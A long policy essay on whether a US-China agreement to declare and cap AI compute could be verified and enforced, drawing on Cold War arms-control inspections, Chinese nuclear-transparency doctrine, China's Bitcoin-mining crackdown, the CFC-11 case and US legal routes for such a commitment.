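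The bigger change came in the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In early 1987 American negotiators still wanted the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time, and many in Washington had expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet side now accepted intrusive inspections but insisted that they apply equally to American companies and to American bases in Europe. American intelligence agencies worried about what Soviet officials might see at the agencies' sites, and defense contractors worried about their other projects. Washington dropped the demand in August.

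The treaty signed that December allowed short-notice visits only to sites on the declared lists, up to 20 a year at first and fewer later. It also let Soviet inspectors watch the gate of a factory in Utah. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, the treaty was the first of its kind to include a full and detailed exchange of data and reliable verification of the weapons' destruction. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

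American officials had a reasonable argument for asking for less. The treaty now banned a whole class of missiles worldwide, so a single missile seen after the deadline would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to count how many remained. But the United States also retreated in the chemical weapons talks, where the goal hadn't changed. It had proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1984, and by 1991 it was asking for limits to protect sensitive sites.

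### Who loses more?

Many American conservatives held that a closed society gains from almost any arms agreement. They argued that an American president who broke a treaty would have to hide the spending from Congress and the work from thousands of employees who could talk to reporters. A Soviet leader faced neither problem, so an agreement that nobody could verify would bind only the United States. Verification would help only to the extent that it could find what Moscow hid. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 critique, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, added that vague treaty language let Moscow dispute whether it had broken the rules.

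Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the government's arms control agency, argued in "After Detection—What?" (Foreign Affairs, 1961) that even good detection might not be enough to deter cheating. A government thinking of cheating will also consider what would happen if it got caught, and a democracy might do little. Its evidence might come from secret sources that it couldn't reveal, its allies might doubt the evidence, and the leaders who had signed the treaty would be reluctant to admit that it had failed. By the time voters had agreed to pay for a response, the violator might already have what it wanted.

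Khrushchev's objections lead to another complaint, that the same number of inspections reveals more about a closed country than an open one. Foreigners visiting an American base would learn little they couldn't have read, while those visiting a Soviet base would see things no outsider had seen. If secrecy hides weakness, as it did in the Soviet Union in 1960, each visit also makes it harder for the host to deter an attack. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), Khrushchev's answer, given to the American negotiator John McCloy in July 1961, was to match verification to each stage of disarmament. Inspectors would arrive as the weapons they could help an enemy target disappeared.

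Both complaints can be true, because the same secrecy makes cheating easier and gives a state more to lose from inspection. Political scientists have since built formal models of that trade-off. The American retreat in 1987 complicates both complaints, though, because it showed that the United States had secrets it would give up a good deal of verification to protect. Those secrets were in factories and intelligence sites, while the published facts that made the country look open were mostly budgets and missile totals.

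### A radar and a germ weapons program

Two Soviet violations show that verification depended heavily on what Moscow was trying to hide. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defense. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

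The conservatives were right that Moscow would cheat, but it couldn't hide a building as large as the Krasnoyarsk radar. Iklé's worry was better founded, since the United States protested for six years without any quick way to undo the violation. Soviet officials replied with accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 they let a group of American congressmen visit the site, which revealed little that satellite images hadn't already shown. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally admitted the violation in October 1989, after Washington made clear that the radar was an obstacle to a new treaty on strategic weapons.

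In May 1986, President Reagan said the Soviet Union had not kept its commitment to observe the SALT limits, and that the United States would in future base its forces on the Soviet threat rather than on those limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That November, the United States exceeded one of the limits. In this case, detection led to more American weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons program fits the conservatives' fears much better. Moscow signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its program under the cover of a civilian drug and biotechnology agency. The program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention the next year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected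 American scientists believed them. Analysts could see the buildings in satellite photographs but could not tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. The West grasped the program's scale only after a senior Soviet scientist from the program defected to Britain in 1989. Soviet hosts still misled the American and British experts who toured some of the sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

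The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so Moscow could sign it without giving up any secrecy. The United States had publicly given up its own program in 1969, but this openness didn't earn it much trust. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program, wrote after defecting that he had believed the United States had a secret program until he toured American sites in 1991.

### What carries over to compute

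Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, a large AI data center is big, takes a long time to build and needs a lot of power, all of which make it easier to detect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that AI compute is detectable, quantifiable and concentrated in similar ways to nuclear material. He notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That should make it harder to build up an unreported supply of new chips than of nuclear equipment, although smuggling weakens the comparison.

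Satellites can't show what a data center does with its chips, so in that respect it is closer to the biological program, and negotiators who want to limit training can't copy SALT. They would need access, insiders or some kind of monitoring on the chips. Access alone may not be enough when the host controls the tour, as the 1991 visits showed.

SALT limited things that outsiders could see, and that approach suits a cap on total compute. The promise not to interfere with satellites could become a promise not to hide cooling equipment or power lines. Under SALT II, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, whatever was inside. An equivalent rule for AI would count every building as full of the best chips its power supply could run.

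Such a rule would put China at a disadvantage by overstating its computing power. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, Huawei's 170-megawatt site in Horinger would count as about 200,000, roughly two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate, because Huawei's chips use more power for the same work. Beijing would ask for a lower rate, and Washington would then have to check which chips were inside.

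Negotiators also have to decide how much cheating they can tolerate. The CIA's *SALT II*, a verification paper from the 1970s, argued that the United States needed to detect only a covert buildup large enough to matter strategically. Baker and colleagues use the same logic for their threshold of thousands of chips. But the CIA's standard was easier to apply to missiles, because a few dozen extra silos would not have changed the balance between two countries that each had more than 2,000 launchers and bombers. Nobody knows how much hidden compute would be enough to matter in AI, and the amount may fall as training methods improve.

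Other parts of Cold War verification depended on the weapons themselves. A silo was fixed in place, had one purpose, and belonged to the government that signed the treaty. In 1979 the American delegation could get its count of 1,054 launchers from the Pentagon, but no federal office today could supply the equivalent number for AI chips. The INF Treaty also had the advantage of banning a whole class of missiles, so a photograph of one could prove a violation. Nobody is proposing to abolish data centers, so a photograph of one would not prove a violation.

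The American retreat of 1987 is probably the closest political precedent. If American negotiators begin by demanding access to any building in China, Beijing will probably accept and ask for the same access in Virginia.

Iklé's question may be harder to answer for compute than it was for radars. Moscow admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation six years after the Americans found it, but the radar was unfinished and gave the Soviets no benefit in the meantime. An undeclared AI cluster would be useful from the day it was switched on. Six years later its chips would be obsolete, but its operator would already have the models trained on them.

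## Does transparency favor the stronger party?

Chinese officials and scholars have argued for decades that openness favors the stronger side. They developed the argument to explain why China keeps its nuclear forces secret, and it is unclear whether any of them has applied it to compute. For compute, the argument would be partly right. A detailed Chinese declaration would show American officials where their sanctions are working and where they are failing, while an American declaration would give Beijing much less to act on. But China's nuclear secrecy is mainly meant to protect a small force from a surprise attack, which is barely a concern for data centers, and secrecy encourages rivals to assume the worst.

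### Why a small force hides

Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, set out the Chinese reasoning in a chapter of *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), edited by Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua University, and Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment.

Wu compares three ways of deterring a nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union had so many weapons that neither could destroy all of the other's in one strike, so they could safely exchange exact numbers and even the coordinates of their bases. Britain and France have far fewer, but each keeps at least one quiet submarine on patrol, and publishing the number of missiles doesn't help anyone find it. China had a small arsenal, land-based missiles that were not usually on alert, and submarines too noisy to hide. It could not be sure that its weapons would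 survive a first strike, so it relied on the attacker being unsure whether it had destroyed them all.

Suppose an attacker has found 50 Chinese launchers. If it knows that China has exactly 50, a strike may look safe. If China might have 60, ten could survive to retaliate, and the attacker will probably hold back. Publishing the exact number would remove that doubt, even if the locations stayed secret. The United States can publish its total without this problem because it has thousands of warheads and keeps many of them at sea. Wu's own modeling supports his premise. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty* reports that, by Western standards, China's ability to retaliate was "far from 'assured'".

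Wu thinks China can safely reveal the rough size of its arsenal, which he put at no more than 300 weapons, and that announcing new missiles and test flights strengthens deterrence. He would keep exact numbers, locations, accuracy and guidance systems secret. Li expected the number to become less sensitive as Chinese missiles became better at surviving an attack, because China would then depend on hiding their locations rather than their number.

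Other Chinese writers make a more political argument. Teng Jianqun, whom Wu quotes, argues that it makes no sense to hold strong and weak countries to the same standard of openness. A 2012 article in the state magazine Beijing Review argued that a strong country deters others by showing what it has, while weak ones become "even more vulnerable if their limited military resources are exposed". Two scholars in Wu's survey, Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, go further, describing American demands for openness as a trap in which Washington asks for more than its rival can accept, then uses the refusal to discredit the rival and justify containing it.

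Many of these writers also think trust has to come before transparency. Wu cites the 1980s and 1990s, when China let American visitors into almost all its nuclear weapons research facilities, knowing that some were intelligence officers. Relations were good enough for Beijing to accept the risk. The exchanges stopped after a 1999 US congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs.

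### Intentions before numbers

The Chinese government set out its current policy in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that its State Council Information Office published in November 2025. The white paper describes transparency about "intentions and policies" as having the most practical value, and cites China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* interprets this as a refusal to be more open about capabilities and locations.

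Putting intentions first makes some sense. Wu notes that the United States worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not Britain's. He also reports the Western answer, that a government can change its policy, or lie about it, much faster than it can build an arsenal.

China's buildup supports the Western answer. Wu dismissed foreign claims that China had thousands of warheads, and he was probably right about the arsenal at the time. But by January 2025 China had at least 600, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and Semafor reports a projection of more than 1,000 by 2030. The official promise to keep the force at the "minimum level required for national security" stayed the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted the growth from it. The white paper also offered only a limited explanation of the buildup, according to the Arms Control Association's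 *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025).

### The largest arsenals first

Beijing has given the same reason for staying out of US-Russian nuclear limits. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that "hostile policies" in Washington forced China to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal. Kinling Lo of the South China Morning Post reported that Fu would consider joining talks only if the United States committed to cutting its arsenal to a size similar to China's.

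The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. That April, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that asking China to join three-way disarmament talks at this stage was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic", and warned that "inappropriate transparency" could undermine stability. In May, China's delegation told a treaty conference that no single transparency measure would suit every country, according to the ministry's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026).

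The tone softened in the autumn. On October 15 the Chinese embassy in Washington said that arms control talks were possible if the United States created the right conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). On November 19 Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not limit weapons or provide for data exchange. The leaders set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

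The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the two largest nuclear powers make deep cuts first. The omission could reflect a real change, or the summit statement may just have been brief. Trump's account suggests that China still makes the demand in private. He told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000, which is more than half of the American stockpile of about 3,700.

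### From warheads to chips

The white paper's passage on transparency, the 2026 statements and Wu's chapter all concern weapons. *What is nuclear order?* (2026), by Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, discusses AI, but mainly as a technology that could help an enemy find or intercept nuclear missiles. The idea that Beijing could make the same argument about compute is therefore an inference.

China has a stronger case for being the weaker party in compute than in nuclear weapons. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, but the five American hyperscalers own about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese customers combined, not counting smuggled chips.

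Wu's distinction between safe and dangerous facts also applies fairly well to compute. Beijing already publishes a national compute total, which is like the rough size of the arsenal. The makers and models of the chips at each site, and the names of the owners, are more like the details he would keep secret. An opponent could use them to block supplies, much as it could use details about an arsenal to aim missiles.

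Washington could easily meet the demand that the stronger side go first on disclosure, because outsiders already estimate the hyperscalers' holdings and confirming them would reveal little. But if Beijing applied Fu's condition to chips, the hyperscalers would have to give up about 93% of theirs before China joined, and no American government would agree to that.

Putting intentions before numbers makes more sense for chips than for warheads in one respect. A warhead has one purpose, while the same cluster can answer customers' questions one week and train a dangerous model the next, so counting chips reveals little about the danger. However, nobody can check a promise about use without seeing how the chips are used, which is the most sensitive thing either side could declare. If Beijing offered a pledge on AI in place of numbers, Washington could not verify it.

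Li's introduction to the 2016 volume suggests another reason for Chinese reluctance. He writes that American analysts usually look for an enemy with the ability and intent to do harm, while Chinese analysts look for situations that leave China vulnerable, even if no particular enemy is behind them. Chinese analysts see falling behind in technology as one of the most dangerous of these situations. Officials who think this way would presumably dislike an agreement that put China's chip shortage on record, even more so if it made the shortage permanent.

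### What each side would learn

If Beijing declared every large AI site each year, along with its owner, power supply, and the number and model of its chips, an American planner could learn at least four useful things.

- **How short of chips China is.** Sites with plenty of power and few chips would show how much more hardware Chinese companies could use if they could get it. Outsiders can now only guess whether Z.ai's 1-gigawatt site, for example, is mostly empty.
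- **How well Chinese factories work.** Yield is the share of the processors on a silicon wafer that come out usable, and chipmakers guard it closely. Imagine that American intelligence thinks Chinese factories made 3 million processors in a year, and that each finished AI chip needs two. If the declarations show 900,000 more chips than a year earlier, at least 1.8 million processors worked, a yield of 60% or more.
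- **Which foreign supplies matter most.** Epoch AI estimated that 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips would depend on memory that was stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled. If new installations of those chips suddenly fell, American officials could infer that the stockpile was running out and concentrate on the remaining smugglers.
- **Whom to sanction.** The owners' names would give the Commerce Department candidates for its Entity List, and the chip models would show which owners had probably bought from smugglers.

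Declaring its compute could hurt Beijing whether the numbers were low or high. If they were low, Washington would conclude that export controls were working and keep them. If they were high, it might conclude that the controls were leaking and tighten them.

An equally detailed American declaration would also give China new information. Public databases probably miss more than 5 million H100-equivalents in American buildings, and a list of sites would help Beijing find them. The list might also reveal clusters that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies use. Chinese planners could set their own targets more accurately if they knew how many chips Google had designed and installed for itself.

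But Beijing has fewer ways to use such information. It can't stop Nvidia from selling chips to Microsoft. Its strongest economic weapon against the American technology industry, control over exports of rare earth metals, doesn't require a list of data centers.

The United States has more to lose from theft. With a list of which building serves which AI developer, Chinese hackers would know where to look for the most valuable models, while American hackers would usually find less worth stealing in the Chinese list. So although openness favors the stronger side when the danger is sanctions, it may favor the weaker side when the danger is espionage.

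### When it pays to reveal

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, 2020) argues that a state that reveals a secret military capability gains deterrence or bargaining power, but gives its rival a chance to counter that capability. A state is therefore more likely to reveal a capability if it has a substitute and its rival would struggle to respond.

Huawei's behavior fits this fairly well. It advertises its future chips but keeps quiet about its memory suppliers, which it could not easily replace if American officials shut them down.

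The Chinese leadership may also see more value in showing strength than it used to. According to Semafor, Zhao has written that China built up its nuclear arsenal largely because its leaders believed that looking weak invited American assertiveness. They might think the same about chips. A verified declaration showing a large and growing stock of Chinese-made chips would help Americans who want to sell more to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in 2025, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

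This strategy is flawed because a declaration can't be selective. A complete list of data centers would show the half-empty halls and smuggled Nvidia servers as well as the Huawei clusters. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that only about half the compute in China is Chinese-made, so Washington could just as easily take the list as proof that China still needs American chips.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals often can't find a level of monitoring that shows enough to prove compliance without showing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. One of their cases is Iraq, which destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but remained evasive about them. Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran seeing Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out.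 The United States invaded in 2003 over suspected stockpiles and found none.

### Worst-case estimates

Foreigners who lacked information about China's arsenal have sometimes made very high estimates of its size. In a footnote, Wu cites a Georgetown University team's estimate of 3,000 weapons and a Russian estimate of 1,600 to 1,800. He responds that the nuclear material China had produced was enough for at most a few hundred. Jiang defends China's record but acknowledges that low transparency leads Western countries to speculate, and that a poor understanding of intentions contributes to worst-case assessments in the United States. He recommends regular talks between the two governments to increase transparency.

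A state with a small nuclear force can benefit from this kind of mistake. In an earlier article, Wu observed that adversaries who can't see whether a missile works will probably assume that it does as soon as China deploys it, so China could deter an attack before its missiles were fully ready. With compute, an overestimate gives much less protection. American companies that overestimate their Chinese competitors won't stop training models. They will more likely ask for money and permits to go faster, and Congress will have a stronger argument for tighter export controls.

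In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it couldn't discuss because of export controls. DeepSeek had reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version made for the Chinese market. Both figures could be true, since a company can own many more chips than it uses for one model. But DeepSeek had not published its total, so it had no easy way to rebut him.

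Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, based on its memory supply, gives a similar ceiling for Chinese-made chips. It is less firm than Wu's ceiling for warheads because smugglers can bring in more memory and Huawei can switch to a slower type.

### Does a data center need to hide?

Secrecy matters less for data centers than for missiles. A missile's purpose is to threaten retaliation, and it can't retaliate if the enemy destroys it before launch. A data center works just as well if a rival knows its address. If China declared Horinger, Huawei's customers there would notice no difference. The largest sites would also be difficult to hide from satellites.

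In the American paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang, the executive who doubted DeepSeek's figures, argue that a state would probably sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of very powerful AI. They expect the threat of sabotage, escalating from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers, to deter such attempts. A Chinese planner who took this seriously would have reason to hide important clusters from attack. American planners would too, although they have far more sites and could lose several without losing their lead.

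### What China already shows

China is more open about AI than about its nuclear weapons. Its government regularly publishes compute totals, while the US government publishes none. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers let anyone download the weights of many of their models, so foreign laboratories can test their capabilities. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret.

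This openness is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems. The totals are the kind of rough figure that Wu considers harmless or even useful, and Beijing doesn't break them down by chip maker. Published weights show how good a model is but not how many chips its developer owns. Publishing them is also mostly a commercial decision, since a company with fewer customers abroad can win users by giving its models away.

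China's record on chemical weapons is a better reason to doubt that it would always refuse inspectors. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The State Council Information Office says this is more than any other country. Wu adds that the United States pushed for on-site inspections during the negotiations, while China wanted more limits on them. After the treaty was complete, the US Senate added restrictions, while Chinese officials and companies welcomed the inspectors.

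The chemical rules apply to every member, so they did not single China out. The inspectors also work for an international organization that can't put a Chinese factory on a blacklist. A compute declaration exchanged directly with Washington would go to the government that runs the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

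## Which government could better carry out a compute commitment?

If Beijing dropped its objections and the two governments agreed to declare their large AI clusters every year and to cap them, each would have to make its own companies, agencies and local officials comply for as long as the agreement lasted. China's government could start sooner, because its officials can shut down a data center without a new law. The American government would need Congress for nearly any rule that bound private companies, which could take years. But outsiders could see whether an American rule was working, while Beijing could make exceptions secretly. Neither government has kept a steady policy on AI chips for long.

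### What Beijing can order without a new law

The Chinese Communist Party chooses the country's governors, mayors and heads of large state-owned companies, and its discipline commission can detain and expel those who disobey. Officials approve new data centers and state-owned companies run the grid, so a project that officials oppose can lose its permit or its electricity. Officials also give companies informal instructions, often called "window guidance", in meetings or by phone. These instructions are rarely published, so foreigners usually learn of them from leaks.

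In September 2025 China's internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. That autumn regulators told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the rest case by case. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) attributes this account to two unnamed sources, who didn't know whether the order covered the whole country. If it did, it would reach most Chinese data centers, since most have received some state money.

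In January 2026, as Washington began considering licenses for Nvidia's more powerful H200, Chinese customs officials said the chip could not enter the country. Other officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that by July, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could ask to buy a limited number, possibly below 200,000 in total, if they said how many they wanted and why. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of compute for training. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

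China's government can ration one chip among its largest companies, buyer by buyer, so it already has much of what it would need to enforce a cap. Its hold on smaller buyers looks weaker. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) that relied on restricted Nvidia chips. Some belonged to ventures backed by local governments, which the 2025 order may have covered. The total includes buildings and plans as well as chips, and some of the chips may never have arrived, according to AsiaOne's report of the findings, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). But the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

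Local officials also find some orders more attractive than others. After Beijing made data centers a priority, developers launched more than 500 projects by 2024, and as much as 80% of the new capacity reportedly sat idle the next year, according to a commentary in Asia Times (2025). President Xi publicly warned against overinvestment. Under a cap, the same officials would have to turn investment away, and they would have strong reason to move slowly.

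### Switching off the Bitcoin miners

China's campaign against Bitcoin mining is a rough test of a compute cap, because miners also fill buildings with specialized chips that use a lot of power. Their machines compete for new bitcoins by making guesses, and the network's total speed, in exahashes (million trillion guesses) per second, is public. In May and June 2021 the central government called for a crackdown, and provinces began closing mines. Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected sites within two days.

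*Bitcoin mining* (2022), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that the Bitcoin network's total computing speed fell to 57 exahashes per second on June 27, 2021. That was less than a third of the 194 it reached in December, when it had nearly recovered to its level before China's ban on mining. Figures for a single day are noisy, but miners can't easily fake a drop that size across the whole network. A large part of the world's mining machines shut down within weeks, and no American agency could have forced them to.

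China's measured share of world Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then returned to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. They locate miners by internet address, so a Chinese miner who connects through a server in Germany counts as German. Many miners had probably kept working behind foreign addresses until the danger seemed to pass. If so, the fall to zero and the sudden rebound were both partly measurement errors. *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share was already dropping sharply before the crackdown, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline.

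Five years later China still had 12% of world mining, about 115 exahashes per second, the third-largest share after the United States and Russia, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). Philpot works for a company that sells services to miners, and his figures are estimates. If they are roughly right, and the illegal mines use 20 joules per trillion hashes, which is typical of fairly new machines, those mines draw about 2.3 gigawatts, more than 13 times the power of the computing equipment at Huawei's Horinger site.

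One case shows how a local party chief could hide a crypto mine from other officials. From 2017 to 2021, Xiao Yi, the party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave mining companies money and cheap power. The mining used a tenth of the city's electricity. Xiao presented one of the companies as a model big data business and told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect, according to Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, adds that prosecutors accused him of having departments fabricate statistical reports.

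The party expelled Xiao in November 2021, its first expulsion over corruption linked to mining, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. A court later sentenced him to life in prison, but he had also taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023), so the sentence is weak evidence of the penalty for mining alone. It would still frighten other officials, though the party's own inspectors had apparently been fooled for four years.

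An AI training cluster would be harder to hide than a cryptocurrency mine in one way, because training a large model normally takes thousands of chips with fast links between them, while miners can spread their machines over many small sites, some of them off the grid. It would be easier to hide in another way, because Xiao had to disguise a mine as a data center, and an AI cluster would not need that disguise.

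### A banned gas from eastern China

The miners were breaking a domestic rule, but the case of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, involved a promise to other countries. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that China and nearly every other country have joined, required production to end by 2010. From 2013 the amount in the atmosphere fell more slowly than it should have, and scientists suspected that someone was making it again.

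Two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, detected CFC-11 in polluted air from China. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn, Rigby et al., 2021) combined the readings with models of the wind to estimate how much eastern China was emitting.

| Years | Emissions from eastern China (metric tons a year) |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200 |
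| 2014–2017 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 |

NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the global monitoring networks, reports in its *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) that most of the rise and fall came from Shandong and Hebei, the province that surrounds Beijing. The gas was probably used to make insulating foam. Factories must have kept making it for several years in an industrial region close to the capital, and the evidence became public through foreign instruments. There is no sign in these studies that the central government approved of it.

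Beijing can claim some credit for the fall in emissions. Scientists announced the global problem in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China in 2019, and by then emissions were dropping quickly. But two related chemicals had already begun to decline one to two years earlier, which led Park and colleagues to date the drop in production to 2017 and 2018. Some factories may therefore have closed before the scandal broke. Park and colleagues say only that the recovery was "perhaps" due to timely reporting and to action by Chinese industry and government.

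A foreign government could take some comfort from this. Beijing had little to gain by protecting a few foam suppliers, and the problem shrank once outsiders could point to two provinces. But a hidden AI cluster gives off no gas that a station in Japan can trace, and its owner might be a company or an army unit that the leadership wanted to protect. Both cases are evidence about Beijing's ability to control other people, and they can't show what it would do if it wanted to break the rule itself.

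### Washington's four routes

An American president has several ways to make a promise to China, and the easier ones are also easier to undo.

| Route | Who must approve it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | A later Congress, with the president or over a veto |
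| Executive agreement | The president | Any later president |
| Rule under existing powers | A federal agency | A later administration, or a court |

A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if every senator is present. The comprehensive nuclear test ban got only 48 in 1999. Ratification would not necessarily bind the companies, either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that the president can't make them enforceable by order. For the same reason, the chemical treaty's inspections had to wait for a separate act. A compute treaty that limited private companies would almost certainly need one too.

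Congress could approve the deal by statute instead of by treaty, as it did in 1972 for the limits on missile launchers. A statute needs only a simple majority in each chamber, though Senate rules usually raise that to 60 votes in the Senate. A 1961 law also bars the president from agreeing to limit American "armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested whether a cluster of AI chips counts as an armament, but if the cap covered the Pentagon's own clusters, senators who disliked the cap would surely argue that it does.

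Without new legislation, the president could declare the government's own clusters and probably promise not to expand them. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court even let an executive agreement with Iran cut off American companies' lawsuits, partly because Congress had long accepted settlements of that kind. But Congress has never accepted a president's right to tell companies how many computers they may own, so the closer precedent for such limits is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). In that case, the Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it.

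Agencies could try to stretch existing laws to cap AI chips, but export controls don't cover domestic sales, and the Defense Production Act, the basis for the revoked reporting order, is much easier to defend as a way to demand information than as a way to impose a cap. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies when a statute is ambiguous. A cap would be easy to challenge in court because the industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI chips.

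The companies could get most of what they wanted without winning in court. American cryptocurrency miners ended the 2024 survey of their power use by suing. Chinese miners lost their power supply in 2021 and had no comparable way to resist. AI companies and their investors have far more money than the miners, and they have begun to spend it on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in funding commitments.

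### After Congress acts

If a rule survived all this, anyone, including an analyst in Beijing, could read it and know whether it was still in force. Companies that broke it would face fines, and the cases would leave public records. In 2023 the Commerce Department fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling more than 7 million hard drives to Huawei in breach of export rules, and published the order. By contrast, outsiders know about China's instructions on the H200 only from unnamed sources, and the policy could change again without anyone abroad hearing of it.

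A recent US registry failed even though a statute required it. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021 over a presidential veto, required more than 30 million companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. Companies sued, and a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide weeks before the main deadline. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies, which were almost all of those required to report, although Congress had not repealed the act. This should worry anyone negotiating with Washington over a list of chip owners more than the revoked order does, because a law was supposed to be safer than an order.

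The failure was at least public, since the Treasury announced the exemption and a foreign government could have read the announcement the same day. American courts would help much less if the government itself were hiding a cluster, because judges often defer to claims of military secrecy and few people would have the right to sue.

### Who keeps a promise longer?

Political scientists have long argued that democracies are better at binding themselves. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public military threat and then backs down loses support at home, a penalty he called "audience costs". He expected threats from democratic leaders to be more believable because these leaders face voters, and other scholars have applied the idea to agreements.

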